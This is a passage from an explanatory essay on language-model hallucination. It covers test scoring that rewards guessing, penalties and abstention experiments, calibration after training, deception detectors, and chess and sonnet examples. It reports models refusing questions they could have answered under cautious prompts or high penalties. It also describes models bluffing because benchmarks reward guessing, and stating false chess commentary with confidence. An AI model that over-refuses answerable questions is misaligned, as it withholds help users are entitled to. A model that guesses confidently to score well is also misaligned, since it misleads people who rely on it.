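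A feature's label is weak evidence that the model is lying. Researchers name a feature after looking at texts in which it is active, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their labels are rough interpretations that miss considerable detail. A feature active in stories about liars might also respond to fiction, or to any statement with little support. Tests of lie detectors have had similar trouble. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), earlier benchmarks often failed to distinguish a lack of knowledge from active deception, and detectors that worked on one type of lie often failed on another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) questions whether we should expect a single internal mechanism to be active whenever a model lies.

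A fairer test would measure the same features while a model recalls a fact, guesses one, writes fiction on request, and states something false after giving the right answer elsewhere. If the features were active for guesses and lies but not for fiction, the claim about deception would be much more credible. If they were active for fiction too, they would more likely indicate that the model is making something up.

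## How test scoring rewards guessing, and what changes when errors cost points

A model's network often contains some sign that a detail is missing, but the model answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the answer has any chance of being right. OpenAI gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for a birthday it doesn't know, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, this model would earn about 10 points and state about 3,640 false dates, while a model that always answered "I don't know" would earn no points.

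This holds however little the model knows. One of the possible answers must be right, so at least one has a chance above zero of being correct, and giving that answer beats abstaining on average.

### Putting a price on errors

The calculation changes if each error costs L points. A right answer still earns 1 and abstaining still earns 0, so the average score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call t. The table shows the thresholds for four penalties and the average score for an answer that is 60% or 80% likely to be right.

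| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only above (t) | Average score at 60% | Average score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

OpenAI's 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a wrong answer at a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2. The correct penalty is 3, from the preprint's formula t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

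A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining, and nothing for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75, it makes sense to answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scoring system into the one with negative marks.

The idea is old. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and the preprint lists exams that penalise wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students know the rule in advance, so they can decide when a guess is worthwhile.

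### What popular tests reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards (public rankings of models) to see how common right-or-wrong marking is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) each rank models on a test of their own. Of the ten different tests these leaderboards use, nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

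WildBench is the exception. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

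Ten tests are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. HELM also includes tests outside its main ranking that credit "I don't know", and Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error next to its accuracy scores. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be perfectly calibrated by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time. The best-known rankings of 2025 did not penalise errors, although developers sometimes do. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which subtracts a point for each error.

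Which of two models looks better can depend on the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They asked each question once on its own and once with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
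| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5-mini on accuracy but makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of one point, o4-mini would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, −0.05. Both would have done better by never answering, which scores zero, though GPT-5-mini only slightly.

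The last two rows suggest that the models have about equal knowledge. When GPT-5-mini had to answer every question, it got another 5.8% of them right and 55.9% wrong. About nine in ten of these extra answers were wrong, so most of its abstentions were sensible.

### How a score can change a model

Developers can use right-or-wrong marks as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the marks directly affect the model's weights. They can also use test scores to choose between training methods, data and versions of a model. Kalai and colleagues emphasise this indirect influence. OpenAI's summary for general readers accepts that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but argues that they motivate developers to build models that guess.

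The evidence for the indirect influence is circumstantial. Companies publish scores from many of these tests when they release a model, and a 2025 survey of the field found that hallucination tests had "struggled to gain traction". Companies probably favour models that score well on the tests they advertise. But Kalai and colleagues do not test whether a developer that stopped ranking models by accuracy would end up with a more cautious one. Companies can also resist the pressure, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

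The reward used in training affects how much a model guesses, at least in small models. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which they trained each of three small open models with two different rewards. One gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions, and the other penalized errors. They then scored the models on two sets of factual questions, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for an error and 0 for abstaining. The models trained with the penalty scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question.

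### What post-training does to calibration

A model that abstains at the right times needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. Pretraining tends to provide one, for the same reason it leads models to invent birthdays, but later training can distort it. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, for example, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning than before.

Rewarding a model only for right answers might make it overconfident. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these are also their real chances of being right. If it picks answers at random in those proportions, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but if it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for accuracy therefore pushes the probability the model gives A towards 100%, although A is still only 60% likely to be right.

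*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model, became overconfident even in its wrong answers during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program checks each final answer against a known solution. As the model trained on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its reasoning also became more accurate, so developers have a good reason to use such rewards despite the overconfidence.

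Other kinds of post-training can also make models overconfident. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

But the models' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. When Moon rescaled each model's confidence with a single temperature setting, nearly all the difference in calibration disappeared. Preference optimisation seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it, which makes the miscalibration easier to correct.

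Simple fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them, according to a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues that the preprint cites. Such examples probably teach a model to state facts it does not know from pretraining, and it may then do the same for questions the examples don't cover. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma for developers. Teaching a model to answer "I don't know" may lead it to withhold things it does know, but training it only on correct answers forces it to guess.

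One way out is to reward honest statements of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the usual reward. This score is the squared difference between the confidence a model states, q, and the result, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward is

y − (q − y)²

then a wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p². The model does best by stating its true chance, and it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and this version improved it.

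Some reward schemes favour overconfidence and others underconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of schemes, and the models generally developed the bias favoured by the scheme they were trained with. Models that write their confidence as a number also tend to use only a handful of different values, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026).

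### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model each test's scoring rules for errors and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. A single model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They ran an experiment to see whether such a test would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination.

The method has a model answer the same question twice, independently, and then judge whether its answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". Like semantic entropy, this consistency check can catch guesses that vary but not a mistake the model makes every time.

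In February 2026, the researchers tried the check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the guide to their code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The researchers compared the score of the checked answers with the average score of the two unchecked ones, first with the plain question and then with the scoring rule added. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score without the check and then with it.

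| Model | Plain question, no penalty | Stated rule, no penalty | Stated rule, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every score, and it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

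The middle column is less informative than it looks because its small gains come from giving each model a second try. The researchers could not use the same check when the rule was never to abstain, so they had each model pick the better of its two answers instead.

The researchers also rescored the answers to the plain questions with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, which the prompts had not mentioned. Gemini's score still rose with the check, from 0.43 to 0.52, and the other three models' scores rose too. A penalty therefore makes the check worthwhile whether or not the prompt mentions it. Because this score is accuracy minus the error rate, it can also be used to work out how many errors the check removed. Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%.

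Stating the rule also helped by itself, because the models adjusted their answers to it. Without the check, stating the penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. In all cases but one, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

They did not abstain enough, however. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models had been told to answer only when their confidence was above those levels, so they were overconfident.

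### Asking a model to abstain

In other experiments, stated penalties had much less effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. They told the models to maximise their score and set penalties for wrong answers as high as 100, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also describes models answering almost everything, even when the best policy was mostly to abstain.

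One possible reason for the difference is that Kalai and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt, while Mohamadi and colleagues gave the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Wording can matter a lot. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. But when the researchers tried 20 paraphrases at a threshold of 100%, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of them.

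Moon's results show that a high abstention rate can be misleading. Twelve versions of small open models abstained on 20% of questions on average when the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offered phrase and hardly at all to the threshold.

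Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested seem to do better, but a rise in abstentions alone does not show that a model is following the rule.

Such prompts also make models refuse questions they could have answered. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking models for a best guess after each abstention. They used PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known subjects. Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were false. When the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, 22% of its answers were false, but it answered 29% of the questions and withheld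 more than half of the correct answers it could have given. Given the same instruction, the small Llama-3-8B model refused nearly every question.

In their own prompt, Zong and colleagues ask the model to estimate its confidence, state the score for each outcome and add principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and withheld only 19% of its correct answers, but 36% of the answers it gave were false. They prefer this balance because the abstentions are better targeted at wrong answers.

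The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. Under this scoring, GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining. The blunt instruction to say "I don't know" would have been the better choice, with an average of about 0.45. Which prompt is better therefore depends on how much worse a false answer is than a missing one.

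### Training a model to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward in training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative reward for an error. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with penalties from 0 to 10. The table gives the results for three of them. (The share of right answers in the last row is what remains after errors and abstentions.)

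| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

The small penalty removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. The large one cut errors further but lowered the share of right answers by about 26 points, losing roughly three right answers for every error it prevented. That loss may be acceptable if a mistake could injure someone, but it would annoy a student checking homework.

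The penalty can also be too high for a model to learn anything useful. When the researchers trained a smaller model on logic puzzles, a penalty of 10 temporarily made it abstain on 97% of even the easy puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

Asking several models in turn can recover some of the lost answers. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious copy first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever the reply was "I don't know". This raised the share of right answers to 90%, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. But the share of wrong answers also rose again, to about 10%, because the last copy had never learned to abstain.

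A single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the user states would be more convenient than separate copies, each trained for one penalty. The researchers tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt. It abstained more often as the penalty rose, but the rate increased by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separate copies.

Moon had a similar problem after training a small model at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not used in training. Its caution also depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93%.

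Terven and colleagues give one reason why reinforcement learning may struggle here. Their method has the model answer a question several times and reinforces the replies that score higher than the others. If every reply attempts an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount. The differences between them stay the same, so the model can learn about the higher threshold only if it abstains in some of its replies.

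A separate selector worked better. It estimates whether an answer is right and shows the answer only if the estimate is above the threshold. The selector was trained on 8,000 answers that Qwen3-14B had given to trivia questions. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the system showed answers to 31% of new questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The original model, with only the threshold in its prompt, answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong.

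Per 100 questions, the selector cut wrong answers from about 34 to between four and five, and right answers from about 45 to 26. It worked less well on a second set of questions, where 43% of the answers it showed were wrong and its average score was below that of a system that never answers.

### Users who state no threshold

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. A parent asking about an infant's medicine wants more caution than someone asking what an acronym stands for, but neither will specify a confidence threshold such as 0.9. A model that follows stated thresholds perfectly could still misjudge how much caution the parent needs.

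A company could set a threshold in the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, but one setting for all questions would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests could also leave the penalty unstated and vary it with the context, to measure whether a model can tell how serious an error would be. They prefer to state the rule because the harm of different errors is difficult to judge.

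The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out many useful replies. Answering "sometime in autumn" when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday is honest and informative, but a test that requires an exact date would give it no credit. The categories don't cover clarifying questions either, such as asking which PGGB the user means.

Changing a test's scoring also does not change the models that have already taken it. In the open-rubric experiment, the four models' weights stayed the same, and the lower error rates came from the consistency check and the instructions. The experiment shows that a penalty would give developers a reason to adopt such a check, but not that they would. The check requires two answers and a comparison for every question, and customers may prefer a cheaper chatbot that nearly always has an answer.

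## Why chess and sonnets leave less room for false assertions

A penalty for wrong answers works only if someone can tell which answers are wrong. A short program can immediately detect an illegal chess move, but detecting an invented birthday requires a record of the real one. This is one reason for the common advice to trust chatbots more with rule-governed tasks, such as playing chess or writing sonnets, than with questions about obscure or subtle topics.

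Some tasks leave less room for false assertions for three reasons, which don't all apply to the same tasks. Rules recur in every example, so a model can learn them, unlike a birthday it has never seen. Errors may be visible in the output, where a reader, a program or a training reward can detect them. And some tasks involve few claims about the world, so there are few facts to get wrong. Chess benefits mainly from learnable rules and visible errors. A sonnet has a learnable form and makes few factual claims, unless it is about something real.

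### From a game record to a legal move

Every standard game of chess starts from the same arrangement of pieces, and players write down their moves in a compact notation. "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" means that White moved the pawn in front of the king to the square e4, Black moved the opposite pawn to e5, and White brought a knight to f3. Anyone who replays these moves arrives at the same position. In symbols, if sₙ is the position after n moves and mₙ is the nth move, then

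sₙ = f(sₙ₋₁, mₙ), and mₙ₊₁ must belong to L(sₙ)

Here f updates the board and L gives the set of legal moves in a position. Both are the same in every game.

In the example, Black can bring out a knight to c6, which is a standard reply, or move the king to e7, which is legal but terrible. Moving the king to d6 is illegal because the king can't get there in one move. All of this follows from the record and the rules alone. The record also shows details that a picture of the board would not, such as whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle.

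A language model can play chess by continuing the written record of a game. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes giving a model a heading that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, followed by "1. e4". The model continued with "e5". For its next move, it received the whole record again with White's reply added. Memorised games are of little use after the opening, because most games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded before.

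However, the model is still predicting text, not trying to win. Carlini showed this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model responded by bringing out its own king, one of the worst replies. Carlini guesses that people who face this opening are usually not playing seriously and copy the joke.

### What the early experiments found

Carlini's model was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023 for writing ordinary English. He had it play at least a few thousand moves and saw no illegal ones. Mathieu Acher's blog post *Debunking the Chessboard* estimated the model's chess rating at about 1750 Elo, the level of a good club player, but found an illegal move in 16% of games.

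A very low error rate per move is enough to spoil that many games. If each move has a probability r of being illegal, the chance of at least one illegal move in n moves is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 0.3% and n at 60, this comes to about 16%. The formula assumes a constant risk, but the risk may rise as a game moves away from familiar positions. *A chess game against GPT-4* describes a game that reached move 31 before GPT-4 suggested an illegal king move. When asked to correct it, the model offered two more illegal moves and did not find the only legal one.

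Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI as stating that GPT-4's pretraining data included records of chess games, all from players rated 1800 or higher. He also summarises a theory from the blogger Dynomight, who suspected that models play much worse when a game is presented as a conversation than when they continue the game record. Giving GPT-4o three examples of the task improved its play considerably, which supports the idea that the model had learned more chess than it normally showed.

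In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a model that predicts moves also keeps track of the board. Karvonen trained small networks only on 16 million game records. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Karvonen also trained probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were right about 99.6% of squares, compared with roughly 75% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

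A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Karvonen also edited the internal board. He picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the activity that represented it, leaving the written record unchanged. If the network relied on this internal board, its next moves should have been legal in a position without that piece. After the edit, 92% of its moves were legal in that position, compared with about 41% of the moves it would have made without the edit. This is strong evidence that next-token prediction can teach a network how the pieces move, as well as which moves often follow one another.

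Even so, the network played much worse in strange positions. It won about 70% of games against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish, but only 17% when each game began with 20 random moves. Carlini had similarly found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was about half as good at solving a position when the game record listed implausible moves leading to it, even though the board was identical.

Carlini suggested that the model might have lost track of the pieces, or that it might have taken the odd moves as a sign of weak players and predicted more weak moves. Karvonen's experiment supports the second explanation, at least in part. When he added a pattern of activity associated with highly rated players, the network's win rate after random openings rose from 17% to 43%. The network could make better moves but had been predicting those of a poor player.

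### Chess in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots improved unevenly after that. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. On every turn, a model could request the board and its legal moves. It lost if it gave three invalid responses in a row or went ten rounds of conversation without moving.

Models without special training in reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games because they made illegal moves or failed to follow the instructions, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. These percentages therefore don't measure knowledge of the rules alone. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium reasoning setting. Against a real chess engine, o3 at its low setting earned an estimated rating of 758, only slightly above the average Chess.com player's.

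In August 2025, Google and Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight leading models. Chess.com's report, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, listed three main weaknesses of language models: picturing the whole board, understanding how the pieces interact, and making legal moves. A model that failed to make a legal move in four attempts forfeited the game. According to a secondary account, *Deep Research Report*, Kimi K2 lost all four of its games within eight moves because it could not find legal ones.

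By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings, with ratings well above those of the previous Gemini generation, according to Google DeepMind's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro then took the lead with a rating of 1415 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*).

In October, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gave the same Gemini model an estimated rating of 2201. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was at 2071, and the median grandmaster at 2730. A rating describes results against a particular group of opponents, and these ratings use the scale of the website Lichess. Gemini was also set to reason at length. The gap of nearly 800 points between its two ratings therefore doesn't mean that it improved by that much, and the new estimates come from only 32 games per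 model. Still, a model that often made illegal moves could hardly have done so well.

Giving weaker models a list of legal moves can greatly reduce how often they make illegal ones. In *ChessArena* (2025), a small model trained for chess made illegal moves 30.7% of the time without a list and 0.2% with one. The rate for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a larger reasoning model, fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. A simple program can work out the legal moves perfectly, so the model only has to choose among them.

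### When the position looks unfamiliar

If models had fully learned the rules, a strange position might make them play badly but should not make them play illegally. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with three groups of 500 positions. The first group contained familiar positions, which had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The second came from playing ten random moves for each side. For the third, they scattered both kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board, which gave positions that would almost never arise in a real game.

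| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Illegal moves in familiar positions | After random moves | With scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules for legal moves are the same in all three columns. A chess engine that Pleiss and colleagues tested for comparison made no illegal moves anywhere. The language models had evidently learned a mixture of rules and habits, and the habits helped less when the board no longer looked like a normal game.

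Some of Claude's failures were errors of notation. Pleiss and colleagues counted an answer as illegal if it did not contain a properly written move, and 14.4% of Claude's answers failed for this reason, nearly half of all its illegal answers. But they also had each model give its move in a second notation, and the pattern was the same.

More reasoning helped a great deal but did not eliminate the problem. When the researchers raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate, it made fewer illegal moves in all three groups. It wrote about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per scattered one. On the scattered boards, it still lost about the value of a knight or bishop per move on average, with each illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns.

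Long games are also hard for a model that receives only the moves, because it has to work out where every piece now stands. In *ChessQA* (2025), models that had to convert a list of moves into a board made more mistakes when the list was long. Giving the model the current position avoids this step. But models still had trouble with the scattered positions, even though Pleiss and colleagues had given them the full position in writing.

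General chatbots may have been trained on too little chess relative to other material. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model trained on human games. In positions from randomly generated games, the move it ranked highest was legal 99.9% of the time. When the king was in check, which rules out most moves, the figure was 96.6%. Positions from random games are less strange than boards of scattered pieces, so the comparison with Claude and Gemini is loose. But Allie's results suggest that a network can learn to apply the rules quite reliably outside normal play.

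So the claim that rules are easy to learn because they recur is only partly true of chess. The more dependable protection is that errors are easy to detect. A program checked every move Claude made in the scattered positions, so nobody had to trust them, and ordinary chess software would have rejected the illegal ones.

### A weak move is not a false statement

A program that picks legal moves at random plays terrible chess, but it never makes an illegal move. Pleiss and colleagues used such a program as a baseline. Their scale penalized illegal moves heavily, so the random program outscored GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 without extended reasoning in nearly every group of positions. GPT-5 scored higher than the program only in familiar positions.

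Tests of playing strength measure how well a model chooses moves, not whether it makes false assertions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish, and gives credit only for that move. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best leading model scored below 40%. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the top two solved 75%. A model that chooses the second-best move fails the puzzle, and may lose if it plays that move in a game, but it has not misinformed anyone.

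That changes if the user asks for advice. "The best move is Nf5" is a claim, and it is false if another move is better. A beginner who hears it from a chatbot is no more likely to spot the mistake than a parent given bad advice about milk, unless the beginner also runs an engine. The same applies to any reason the chatbot gives for the move.

### False explanations of legal moves

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave six models chess positions with the move played in each, and asked them to explain the moves to a club player. The researchers then split each explanation into small claims and had GPT-5.4 check them with more than 15 chess tools, which could look up what stood on a square, list the squares a piece attacked, or get an evaluation from Stockfish.

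In one example, the commentary stated that a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to advance along the e-file. The queen had moved to the centre, but it did not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. The sentence reads like sound commentary, so a reader has to look at the board to find the two errors.

| Model | Wrong claims without tools | Wrong claims with tools |
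|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% |

In the right-hand column, the models could use the tools before writing. Gemini's figure needs a qualification because the model used up its tool calls and wrote nothing for about 30% of the positions. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the study, had no tools and got more than half of its claims wrong.

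These models could also praise a blunder. Hebbar and colleagues scored how well the commentary identified bad moves on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed blunders and false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 without tools and 97.6 with them. They attribute the improvement to the model being able to repeat the engine's evaluation, not to a better understanding of chess.

A language model that grades commentary without tools may miss errors as easily as one that writes it. An earlier grading method gave 4.9 out of 5 to a passage in which two of the three main claims were false. When Hebbar and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.4's commentary, it rated 96.9% of the mostly wrong passages as highly relevant, the same share as among all the model's passages.

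Their own checker has limits too. They collected 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently judged false. The checker missed 21% of these, while the same model without tools missed 48%. They also left out claims that the tools could not test, such as general remarks about strategy. A commentary can also be true without being useful, and even the best models mentioned only about 58% of the ideas that expert commentators had considered important.

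Chess offers much less protection against false assertions when a model explains a game than when it chooses moves. The position on the board is enough to refute a false claim such as "the queen attacks the bishop", but the software that blocks illegal moves does not check commentary. A learner should therefore check each concrete claim in an explanation against the board before relying on it.

### What a sonnet has to get right

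A sonnet traditionally has fourteen lines. In English, each line usually has ten syllables that alternate between unstressed and stressed, a metre called iambic pentameter, as in "The rain had left the garden bright and still". Shakespeare's usual rhyme scheme is ABAB CDCD EFEF GG, where lines with the same letter rhyme, making three groups of four lines and a closing couplet. These conventions recur in thousands of poems, and a model can learn them without memorising any particular sonnet.

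A sonnet's rules constrain its form but leave almost everything else open. After "The rain had left the garden", the next word could be "bright", "cold" or "green", and the poem can continue well from any of them. Because the garden is imaginary, a model can spread its probability over 365 suitable words and none of them will be false, whereas a model that does the same over 365 possible birthdays will nearly always pick a false one.

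Uncertainty about the next word is therefore not a sign of hallucination in a poem. A chatbot asked three times for a sonnet about rain will probably write three different poems. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between answers, would be as high as if the chatbot had given three different birthdays for the same person, even though it has invented nothing that anyone would take for a fact.

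Rhyme does require some care, because a line has to make sense and end on the right sound. A model that didn't look ahead might reach the end of a line with no suitable rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids this by planning. Before it begins a line, it activates features for possible rhyming words, and those features influence how it writes the line.

In the researchers' main example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and the model then wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Anthropic's post for general readers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, reports that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they introduced the idea of "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green"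 and no longer rhymed.

The interventions are good evidence that the planned word shapes the line, since changing that word changed the words leading up to it. But the example is a couplet by one small model and concerns only rhyme, so it doesn't show that the model plans the metre of a line or the argument of a whole sonnet.

Metre is harder for a language model in one respect, because tokens don't match syllables any better than they match letters. Spelling doesn't always show stress either: "record" is stressed on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb. *Poller* (2026), a paper on judging poetry, describes earlier tests in which Llama 2, an open model from 2023, had difficulty meeting constraints such as a set number of syllables. It also cites a study in which models accurately recognised poems in fixed forms, whether or not the poems were well known. This fits the idea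 that models learn a form from many examples, though recognising a sonnet is easier than writing one. The Llama 2 result is too old to indicate how often a leading model of late 2026 breaks the metre.

Programs can check part of a poem's form. *Poller* describes a metric that scores rhyme and metre automatically, which its developers tried on ballads and sonnets. In *Shaer* (2026), which concerns a model that writes Arabic poetry, programs score the metre and the number of half-lines, while other language models judge whether the poem fits the user's description. People also evaluate the poems, because no single score captures a poem's quality.

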